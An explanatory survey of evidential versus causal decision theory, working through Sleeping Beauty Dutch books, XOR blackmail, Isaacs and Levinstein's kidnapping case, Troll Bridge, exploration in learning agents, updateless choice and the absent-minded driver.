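*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) uses a bet to show what goes wrong for thirders who follow EDT. In the Sleeping Beauty experiment, suppose that choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each of the two awakenings after tails. Before the experiment, Left has an expected value of 2.5 and Right has an expected value of 2. On waking, the thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2, so she chooses Right, while a halfer would still choose Left. The thirder has counted the second awakening twice, once in her probability for tails and again when she takes her choice as evidence that she chooses Right at both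 awakenings.

Halfers can also end up paying, because a choice in one situation is evidence about what the agent does in very similar ones. Suppose the real and simulated letters are on different paper, one blue and one white, and chance decides which is which. The homeowner would respond to both in the same way. A halfer holding a white letter now has to consider how likely it was that there would be one. If she would pay, a white letter is certain when the house is fine, but has only a 50% chance when it has termites. Her news values become −$6,020 and −$19,802, the same as the thirder's, and she pays. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) argues that both halfers and thirders who follow EDT can be led into a guaranteed loss in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem.

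The reply also requires the predictor to create a simulated reader whose experience is just like the homeowner's, even when he never sends the letter. But he could work out that she would pay just by learning that she follows EDT. An accuracy of 51.3% is enough, so he might be able to predict her choice from a questionnaire.

### Committing in advance, or accepting the verdict

Before the homeowner looks in her letterbox, even EDT has her compare −$10,990 if she would pay with −$10,000 if she would refuse. If she expects that she would pay, she would therefore spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, even after the predictor had made his prediction, as long as she didn't know whether a letter had come. In the online post *Naturalized induction*, a defender of EDT relies on a general version of this point, arguing that because EDT recommends that agents immediately modify themselves to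 choose updatelessly, there is little to disagree about even though EDT is not itself updateless.

This helps people who foresee such letters and can bind themselves. If someone first learns of the scheme by reading the letter, it is too late for her to bind herself, and according to EDT she should pay.

An evidentialist could accept this. Among people who have the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. These are the right people to compare if we should judge a choice by the evidence the agent has when she makes it, as Ahmed held in his reply to Arntzenius. The position is consistent, but the evidentialist loses an argument she had in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers do better on average even if we count everyone who plays. People who would pay when they get the letter do better only if we leave out everyone who didn't get one.

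A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, an online discussion of Treutlein's argument, offers a different defence. Blackmail is an attack, and losing money to an attacker doesn't show that a theory is bad, since attackers who hated causalists could make CDT's followers poorer too. But this predictor responds only to what he expects an agent to do, not to her decision theory, and anybody can avoid losing the $1,000 by being someone who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same distinction to defend Newcomb's problem against the charge that it rewards irrationality. They think it is fair to punish agents for what a predictor expects them to do, but not for how they decide.

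The commenter adds that people often give in to real blackmail, such as ransomware, and think they're better off for it. They may be right, but they pay to get the attacker to unlock their files, whereas the homeowner's $1,000 doesn't get rid of any termites.

### A case without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, but they offer a case of their own that they consider stronger. Kidnappers are holding a man called John. They toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads they will free him unharmed, and if it lands tails they will torture him. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds of the following:

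1. A light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green. If the coin landed heads, these chances are reversed.
2. If the light is green, John has nothing to decide. If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red.
3. The kidnappers erase his memory of the round.

If he pays in the second round, he just loses the dollar, because there is no later light to rig. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

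If John doesn't pay, red is good evidence of tails, and he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he can rule out red followed by green, because paying after a red light guarantees another, which leaves two possible sequences. If both lights are red, the second is no evidence about the coin, so the probability of torture is 90%. If green came first and red second, the evidence from the two lights cancels out, and the probability is 50%. Unless he is certain that this is the first round, his overall probability of torture if he pays is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and under EDT he pays if he dreads torture enough, even though the coin has already landed and nothing he does to the lights can change it.

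The argument depends on what John should believe when he can't tell which round he is in. On a view that Michael Titelbaum called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, when John sees red, he should update his beliefs about the coin only on the fact that he sees red at least once. The chance of that is 99% after tails and 19% after heads, whether or not he is someone who pays. His probability of torture is then 0.99/(0.99 + 0.19), or about 84%, in either case, so he has no reason to pay. Oesterheld, whom Isaacs and Levinstein thank in the paper for his comments, pressed them on this thesis.

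They reply that most philosophers reject it, and then change the case so that it no longer matters. Using a trick of Titelbaum's, they add a second fair coin that decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John now never has the same experience twice, so the thesis doesn't apply. Suppose he sees a dim red light, and would make the same choice if it were bright. His probabilities are:

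| | Chance of a dim red light after tails | Chance of one after heads | Probability of torture, given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| John pays | 94.5% | 14.5% | 86.7% |
| John doesn't pay | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Paying raises the chance of a red light by 4.5 percentage points, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The increase comes from cases in which the dim light comes second and would have been green if he hadn't rigged it. Because these extra red lights are equally likely after heads and tails, they make red weaker evidence of torture.

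So paying lowers John's probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points and costs him at most $2. If he otherwise cares only about money, then according to EDT he should pay as long as torture is at least as bad for him as losing about $61.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this with a company that can predict a customer's migraines and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send random false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. Nobody should buy the false alarms, and EDT doesn't recommend buying them, since the customer would have just as many migraines. But if she has just received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John's payment gives him similar news, since it is evidence that he paid in an earlier round, which would make this red light less worrying.

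Some philosophers think losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality, so Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure they will make the same choice. They also say the case still works if John is less than certain that he would make the same choice in both rounds.

### What Newcomb's problem could not show

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT recommends managing the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box, and two other theories recommend it for reasons unrelated to good news. Functional decision theory recommends it because the agent's decision procedure also determines what the predictor expects. Under cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, people should do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning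 of their lives, before anyone had made a prediction. So taking one box isn't in itself a sign of managing the news, even if evidentialists do it for that reason. Nobody can defend John's payment in the same way, since both CDT and functional decision theory recommend that he keep his dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare their case with several earlier ones. Arntzenius's case requires someone who can predict whether bets will win, and evidentialists lose money only in the long run. In Wells's case, evidentialists and causalists expect to act differently, so Isaacs and Levinstein, like Ahmed, deny that the two groups face the same problem. XOR blackmail needs an exotic predictor, while John, the agent in Isaacs and Levinstein's case, only has to predict himself. John also interferes directly with the signal that brings him bad news.

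In another case, Optional Newcomb, an evidentialist pays to avoid information. Experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. So she pays to stay ignorant, takes only the opaque box and probably finds a million dollars. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less damaging than John's case, because by paying she prevents a later choice that she now expects to regret, while John has no such choice to prevent.

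They also claim that the tickle defence cannot help, because John's actual choice matters, not any feeling that precedes it. This is right if he remains unsure what he will choose, because he is certain that he makes the same choice in both rounds. But a follower of Eells could ask what makes the two choices the same. If John's motives do, and he could tell from them what he does in the other round, then paying now would give him no further news, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. As in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, the objection works only if John still has some doubt after examining his motives.

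Another possible reply is to require that choices be ratifiable, which Isaacs and Levinstein concede would plausibly change the verdict. If John has already decided to pay whenever he sees red, and his hand slips so that he keeps this dollar, he is $1 richer and no more likely to be tortured. So keeping the dollar is ratifiable and paying is not. They don't pursue this reply because ratifiability rules sometimes forbid every option, and because they are criticizing the original form of EDT.

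In 2021, Ahmed proposed a narrower meaning for the complaint that EDT is a theory for ostriches. He called a theory ostrich-like if it tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because having taken it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but say their objection to John's payment doesn't depend on what "ostrich-like" means.

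### Do the people who pay end up better off?

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument favoured EDT in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein think it counts against EDT here. The totals below are for 1,000 prisoners who pay whenever they see red and 1,000 who never pay, assuming that the coins and lights match their probabilities exactly:

| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners whom the kidnappers torture | 500 | 500 |
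| Red lights these prisoners see | 945 | 900 |
| Red lights the other 500 see | 145 | 100 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |
| Total paid | $1,090 | $0 |

The kidnappers torture just as many of the prisoners who pay, and the prisoners who pay lose an average of $1.09 each. Isaacs and Levinstein put this into the form of Ahmed and Price's argument: people who don't pay have a higher average return, everyone can see this, and so EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option.

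An evidentialist could object that John has already seen a red light, so the relevant average is over prisoners who see a red light, not over all prisoners. By that measure paying does better, just as paying the termite predictor does better among people who have his letter. But in Newcomb's problem, evidentialists could point to people who took home more money. Here, the average improves only because the payers get 90 more red lights, half of which go to prisoners who would have gone free anyway.

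## Where do the probabilities come from for acts the agent will not perform?

Every calculation so far has used a news value for each option, including those the agent rejects. On the usual definition of conditional probability, calculating the news value of an act a requires dividing by P(a). If the agent is certain that she won't do a, then P(a) is zero, the calculation divides zero by zero, and the news value of a is undefined.

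### Agents that can predict themselves

Schwarz raised this problem for Susan, who cannot assign a news value to abstaining once she is certain that she will smoke. People are rarely that certain, but a computer program with an accurate description of itself might be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will do exactly one thing, and if its beliefs are detailed and accurate enough, it gives every other act a probability of zero. It then can't follow EDT, because it can't assign news values to the other acts and compare them with the one it will perform.

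A partial remedy is to keep the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, because the value of an unlikely act then depends on what would explain the agent's doing it. In their example, an agent is almost certain that it will choose an inferior act, and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays had disturbed its circuits. Suppose the best act is worth 10, the inferior one is worth 8, and a disturbed agent would pay 5 to be reset. The best act then has a news value of only 5, so the agent chooses the inferior one, as it expected to.

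The cosmic rays resemble the smoking lesion, since they would cause both the act and the harm. But nobody has observed a correlation between the act and the harm, and it exists only because the agent was already confident that it would not choose the best act. A causal agent avoids the mistake by ignoring what its act would reveal about cosmic rays.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Suppose it falsely believes that if it takes the $10 note, it will end up with nothing. Taking the $5 note then has a news value of $5 and taking the $10 note has a news value of zero, so it takes the $5 note. After 1,000 rounds, it has confirmed its belief about the $5 note 1,000 times but gained no evidence about the $10 note.

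An agent that acts on proofs can reach this false belief by valid reasoning. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." Suppose the agent searches for proofs of statements like S and acts on the first proof it finds.

1. Suppose that S is provable, and that the agent finds this proof first. It takes the $5.
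2. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because it doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S is provable, and an agent that searches in the wrong order takes the $5.

One defence is the "chicken rule", which tells the agent to perform an act immediately if it proves that it won't. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can never prove that it won't take the $10. An agent with degrees of belief can follow an equivalent rule and perform any act to which it gives zero probability. This rule keeps every act's probability above zero, so every act has a news value.

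### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which the chicken rule works against the agent. The agent wants to get across a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10 and wading is worth 0, but if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason," a troll will blow it up, and that outcome is worth −10.

In the version aimed at EDT, the agent is certain of anything it can prove and follows three rules:

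- If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses.
- If it gives not crossing a probability of zero, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher news value, and doesn't cross if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. An agent with consistent logic never does this, but it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't rule the possibility out. Let B be the statement "if I cross, the bridge blows up." The agent can reason as follows:

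1. Suppose that B is provable. I am then certain of it, so crossing has a news value of −10 and wading has one of 0.
2. Suppose that I cross anyway. I can't be crossing because it has the higher news value, so I must be following the first rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if B is provable, B is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would blow up, and it wades through the stream. If it had given itself a 1% chance of crossing for a dumb reason and weighed the risk, crossing would have been worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski points out that the agent would still wade if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, because it doesn't weigh the risk.

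He calls this "the real smoking lesion." Inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion, and crossing to smoking. Susan might notice an urge to smoke, but the agent has no way to check that its logic is consistent, so the tickle defence doesn't help it.

One commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and that would also prove its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs has good reason to stay off the bridge, but he doesn't think this justifies the same choice by an agent that can weigh probabilities.

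Demski compares the agent's reasoning in Troll Bridge with that of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would let her checkmate her opponent in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill instead of working out what it would achieve. Demski has defended EDT against objections like this, but says those defences do not work against Troll Bridge.

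Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, which comes from an argument that works only because the agent would act on its conclusion. An agent that crossed because it judged the risk to be small would get across safely. An evidentialist might complain that the troll cheats by responding to why the agent crosses, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought it unfair to punish agents for how they decide. That would be a good reply if Demski were comparing the agents' winnings, but he is not.

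The agent could also avoid the problem by not thinking long enough to find the proof, or by not being fully certain of what it proves. Demski finds this unprincipled, because the agent would then make worse decisions whenever it got better at logic.

### Learning by trying

The simplest way to correct a false belief about the $10 note is to take it. An agent that chooses at random in 2% of rounds will take the $10 in about 10 of every 1,000 rounds, see that it gets $10 each time, and switch. This forced exploration also keeps the probability of every act above zero.

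Optimistic initial estimates can also lead an agent to try each option, without random choices. An agent that starts by expecting $20 from either note will get less than that from whichever it takes first, try the other, and then settle on the $10.

Neither remedy fully solves Troll Bridge. If the troll counts random exploration as a dumb reason, every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. A simple learner that starts optimistic will cross at once and keep crossing, but only because it doesn't look for proofs. *Troll Bridge* describes a more sophisticated learner that may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it discovers the argument above.

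Exploration has a different drawback in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes one box 99% of the time and both boxes 1% of the time, at random. The predictor knows these percentages but can't foresee the random choices, so he fills the opaque box in 99% of rounds. The first row below shows the agent's average winnings, and the second row shows them after the agent has learned from the first results and switched.

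| The agent's policy | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box 99% of the time | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes 99% of the time | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better in each row, so the agent ends up taking both. The numbers are the same as in Jeffrey's ratifiability test, with the agent's policy replacing the decision and its random choices replacing slips. The random choices are not evidence about the prediction, so they show only the causal advantage of taking both boxes.

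In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study programs that estimate the reward of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the program settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. A program that takes one box with probability p earns an average of 5 + 5p, so it would do best by always taking one box, which earns 10. But if it keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on is always taking both, which earns 5. In their version of Death in Damascus, a program that mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate and explores forever can't settle on any policy.

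The result depends on endless exploration. Bell and colleagues note that without it, a program could settle on one box, since it might never get an accurate estimate of what taking both would bring. This can happen to a program that starts with optimistic estimates, say 20 for either choice, and never chooses at random. The predictor foresees each choice, so the program gets 10 whenever it takes one box and 5 whenever it takes both, and it settles on one box. It ends up acting like an evidentialist, whereas random trials with the same predictor and boxes would have led it to act like a causalist.

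The result also depends on whether the predictor can foresee the random choices themselves. If he can, the random trials preserve the correlation between act and prediction, and the program learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their own version, in which he cannot, more realistic for AI systems, because someone who knows a program's code may know how likely it is to perform an act without knowing when it will.

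Oesterheld, a co-author of that paper, had earlier shown that repeating whatever has worked well leads to EDT. The two results are compatible. The exploring program still chooses the act with the best record, as an evidentialist would, but its random choices have removed nearly all the correlation between act and prediction from that record. Its news values therefore rank the acts as CDT does. Demski thinks EDT and CDT agree in this way much more generally.

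An evidentialist could reply that the random trials measured the wrong thing. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving does better in the trial. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they start cutting them off, and journeys take much longer than the trial suggested. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully for a day while the car's reputation stayed the same.

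Training may also influence which theory a language model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports that a model trained on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT correct. The researchers used a very simplified set-up to make the effect easy to observe.

### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

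Another remedy, adopted by some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, is to treat conditional probability as basic, or "primitive," instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent can then be certain that she will take the $5 and still be confident of getting $10 given that she takes the $10. This also answers the argument from Löb's theorem. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is trivially true if she doesn't take it, but its truth no longer determines what she should expect on the supposition that she does.

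However, this allows her to have sensible expectations about acts she is certain she won't perform, but doesn't require her to. She could just as consistently be sure that the $10 note would vanish. To rule that out, she has to rely on what she knows about money and how things generally behave.

### Can EDT recommend doing nothing?

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes it is Better to do Nothing*, uses primitive conditional probabilities to argue that EDT can't even represent some ordinary decisions. Suppose that a woman's computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes, and she knows nothing about repairing computers. She should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend thinks she would reason from two claims:

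1. Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

He argues that an evidentialist can't accept both claims. He thinks that on EDT, the first has to mean that the computer is as likely to work given that she leaves it alone as it is overall. The second has to mean that it is less likely to work given that she tinkers than it is overall. But the overall probability is an average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to do each thing, so if one of them equals the average, the other can't be below it.

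Vassend supposes that the computer freezes about once every three weeks, so it has a two-thirds chance of getting through a week without freezing. Suppose that tinkering would cut this to one-third. The overall chance then depends on how likely she is to tinker:

| Probability that she tinkers | Overall chance of a good week | Chance if she leaves it alone | Chance if she tinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
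| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In the last row, both claims are true. Vassend's proof multiplies the inequality in the second claim by the probability of tinkering, and the inequality still holds after this step only if that probability is above zero. So the proof shows that an evidentialist who accepts both claims must be certain that she will leave the computer alone, not that the claims contradict each other. With primitive conditional probabilities, she can be certain of this and still compare her options.

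If she isn't certain, she has to give up the first claim as Vassend states it, but she will still choose correctly if she follows EDT. She only has to compare the last two columns, and leaving the computer alone is better in every row.

Vassend objects that if the agent gives up the first claim, she can no longer base her overall probability on how often the computer has frozen in the past. But she gathered that record while leaving the computer alone, so it is evidence about the third column, not the second. A causalist who thought she might tinker should also be less than two-thirds confident of a good week. Vassend says a causalist can keep separate probabilities for how the computer behaves when nobody interferes. An evidentialist can use her probabilities conditional on leaving it alone for the same purpose.

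Vassend has a stronger point about where the fourth column comes from. If the agent has never tinkered with a computer, she must rely on what she knows about the effects of tinkering. Vassend argues that if evidentialists may use causal knowledge freely to set conditional probabilities, they can reproduce any verdict of CDT, for example by stipulating that smoking is no evidence of cancer. But an agent's probabilities have to fit all her evidence. If Susan can't tell whether she has the urge to smoke, and knows only that smokers tend to have the lesion, she isn't entitled to that stipulation. Still, evidentialists who hoped, like Jeffrey, to do without causal notions may need them for acts that nobody has tried.

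### Which of these problems does CDT share?

A causal agent can make the same mistake about the $10 note. If it believes that taking the note would leave it with nothing, it will take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong. It too needs exploration or optimism. Random trials suit it better than they suit an evidential agent, because they estimate the causal effects that it bases its choices on.

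Causal decision theory doesn't have the problem of dividing by zero, at least not in the same form. The weights in Lewis's formula are the present probabilities of dependency hypotheses, which are defined even if the agent is certain what it will do. Each hypothesis already specifies what would follow from every act.

On the bridge, a causal agent that gives itself a 1% chance of having a dumb reason to cross can use that 1% unchanged when it evaluates crossing, because crossing wouldn't make its logic inconsistent. It values crossing at 9.8, so it crosses. But it has to treat its act as separate from the reasoning that produces it, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that CDT explains how to do this. The version of CDT they discuss requires a causal diagram in which the act is a single item. A detailed description of a computer includes its transistors but no single item that represents the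 act. A description that leaves out the transistors might omit something important, such as the fact that the computer will overheat if it chooses an act that takes a lot of computation.

The same separation leads a causal agent to confess in a Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein think this is a mistake, because two identical deterministic agents can't choose differently.

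## Does the theory stay consistent over time and across copies of the agent?

People often make a plan and carry it out later, when they know more. Someone who follows EDT can know which plan is best, know that her desires won't change, and still expect to abandon it. A similar conflict arises when an agent has copies, or loses her memory between choices, because she must choose without knowing which copy she is or what day it is.

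### Plans she will not carry out

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the relevant principle "Dynamic Consistency." Suppose someone's basic desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs on whatever she learns, and she knows she will choose rationally at each point. One might then expect that she could rationally adopt a plan in advance if and only if she could rationally carry it out.

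EDT violates this principle in transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see into both boxes and therefore takes both. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent can put on a blindfold before she chooses. Looking has a news value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With the blindfold on, she takes one box and expects $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant, as she would pay to do in Optional Newcomb.

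She doesn't need a blindfold if she can look and still take only one box. That plan is also worth $990,000, and it costs nothing. But once she sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so under EDT she abandons the plan. A causalist would take both boxes with or without the blindfold, so she would pay nothing for it.

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski describes a further problem caused by a perfect predictor. The predictor simulates the agent facing two full boxes, and shows the real agent two full boxes only if the simulated agent takes only one. If she is sure that she is real, she can infer from seeing two full boxes that she will take only one, so taking both has a probability of zero and no news value. Demski thinks a natural way to deal with this is for her to allow that she may be in the simulation.

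In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. The coin lands tails. He explains the rules and asks her for the $100, although she now knows she has missed the $10,000.

Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. She would have spent up to $4,950 to make a binding promise to pay. But now that she knows the coin landed tails, paying has a news value of −$100 and refusing has a news value of zero, so she refuses.

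CDT also recommends refusing, as did timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers, functional and updateless decision theory replaced the timeless theory because it failed in cases like this one.

### Updateless choice and its price

The usual remedy is updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before the agent received her present evidence. A policy specifies what to do for each possible observation. An updateless agent can therefore respond differently to heads and tails, but she doesn't change the weight she gives each possibility after seeing the result. After tails, she still gives heads a weight of one half, so she pays the $100. In transparent Newcomb, she leaves the $1,000 behind.

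The drawback is that she acts against her present evidence. She gives away $100 while certain that she will get nothing in return, and she would do so even if she would never meet the predictor again. She would also pay $9,999, because a 50% chance of winning $10,000 outweighs a 50% chance of losing $9,999. Her only justification is that she would have won if the coin had landed heads, although she knows that it landed tails.

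It is also unclear how far back in her earlier beliefs she should start. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and an even digit counts as heads. The agent calculates the digit and finds it is odd. Before she calculated it, both results seemed equally likely, so an updateless agent who starts from that point still pays, although the digit could never have been even. Demski says that updateless decision theory needs a fixed set of starting probabilities, and that an agent unsure about mathematics keeps revising its probabilities as it thinks. He therefore finds it unclear how to apply the theory to such an agent.

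### Beliefs about which copy one is

If an agent is unsure which of several copies she is or which moment she is in, she can sometimes make the same choices without ignoring her evidence. Two common rules for handling this uncertainty start from the probabilities she initially gave each possible world and rule out worlds in which nobody has her present evidence.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, she keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds and divides each world's probability equally among the copies or moments with her evidence.
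- Under the self-indication assumption, she multiplies each world's probability by the number of copies or moments with her evidence, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, self-sampling gives the halfer's answer and self-indication gives the thirder's. Self-sampling here counts only observers with exactly the same evidence. Other versions count more observers, but this one fits EDT best.

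Philosophers still disagree about which rule is right. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty dreams. Her probability for heads is one half while she dreams, but falls once she learns that the experimenters have woken her today.

Such beliefs can matter if, after heads, the mugger makes his prediction by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears his request might then be the simulation. Under self-sampling, she gives heads a probability of one half. If she cares about the real agent's money, paying has a news value of $4,950, so an evidentialist pays.

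Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study whether the same kind of uncertainty can help causalists. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box if she is simulated, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. On average, taking one box gains $500,000 and loses $500, so a causalist might take one box. As with the termite letter, this doesn't help if the predictor can work out what she will do without simulating her.

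### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. As Battigalli (1997) explains, one of their points was that someone who forgets things may not stick to the best plan, even if her preferences never change.

A driver has to pass two motorway exits that look the same, and when she reaches the second she won't remember the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because she can't tell the exits apart, any plan has to treat them alike. If she always leaves, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. But she can also use a chance device that tells her to continue with probability p. Her expected payoff is then

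4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Now she reaches an exit. She always reaches the first, and under her plan she reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so self-indication makes her 60% confident that this is the first. Suppose she holds that confidence fixed and reconsiders p for this exit and any later one. Her expected payoff is 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p), which is highest when p is 1/3. She seems to have a reason to abandon her plan, although she knew all along that she would reach an exit.

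This calculation doesn't quite match either theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, describes how each evaluates a change of plan. Under EDT, a driver who changes what she does now concludes that she makes the same change whenever she is in this situation, past or future. Under CDT, she assumes that she changes only her current action and follows her plan at the other exit.

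An evidentialist who uses self-sampling can't rule out any of the three routes when she finds herself at an exit, because she reaches at least one exit on every route. The routes have the same probabilities as when she planned, so she still values each p at 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3.

A causalist who uses self-indication also keeps to the plan. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if this is the first exit, given her plan for the second, and 1 if this is the second exit. Overall, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so she has no reason to change the plan.

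Pairing each theory with the other rule gives a worse result:

| Theory and rule | Chance of continuing that she settles on | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with self-sampling | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| EDT with self-indication | 52.8% | 1.275 |
| CDT with self-indication | 66.7% | 1.333 |
| CDT with self-sampling | 74.3% | 1.316 |

### Why each theory fits a different rule

R. A. Briggs explained this pattern in 2010, using bets. Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a Dutch book against halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed heads. A causal halfer considers both bets fair. But if she accepts them all, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, because after tails she buys the losing bet twice.

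An evidential halfer avoids this loss. When she wakes, she reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, so accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. She therefore refuses. A causal thirder considers only today's bet but gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she values accepting at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.3, and also refuses.

Beauty has to count each awakening exactly once to judge a repeated bet by its effect on her total winnings. An evidential halfer counts the awakenings when she adds up her winnings, and a causal thirder counts them when she assigns probabilities. An evidential thirder counts them at both steps, and a causal halfer counts them at neither. Conitzer reports that Briggs proved evidential halfers and causal thirders are immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in variants of it.

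Oesterheld extended the result for EDT from bets to other decisions. He was responding to Jessica Taylor, who had studied agents that remember nothing and act only on what they currently observe.

Taylor found that CDT with self-indication never gives such an agent a reason to leave a policy that is best from the start. As *CDT=EDT=UDT* notes, Oesterheld showed the same for EDT with self-sampling. His argument runs roughly as follows:

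1. Take one observation, such as a red light, and hold fixed what the agent does after every other observation.
2. Self-sampling divides the probability of each possible history by the number of times she sees red in it.
3. Under EDT, she assumes that she acts the same way each time she sees red. Adding up the value over all those times cancels the division.
4. What she does on seeing red can't affect whether she sees red at least once. So EDT ranks her acts by how good the whole policy would have looked at the start.

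EDT may give her no reason to abandon a policy even when it isn't the best one, because she might do better by changing her responses to several observations at once. CDT has this problem even with a single observation. A comment in *CDT=EDT=UDT* changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, so she should always continue. But a causalist who expects to leave at every exit is certain she is at the first. She thinks that if she continued, she would leave at the second and get 0, so she leaves now. An evidentialist compares always leaving, worth 1, with always continuing, worth 2, and continues. Demski had treated the two pairings as equivalent, but he accepted Wei Dai's correction that EDT with self-sampling coordinates better.

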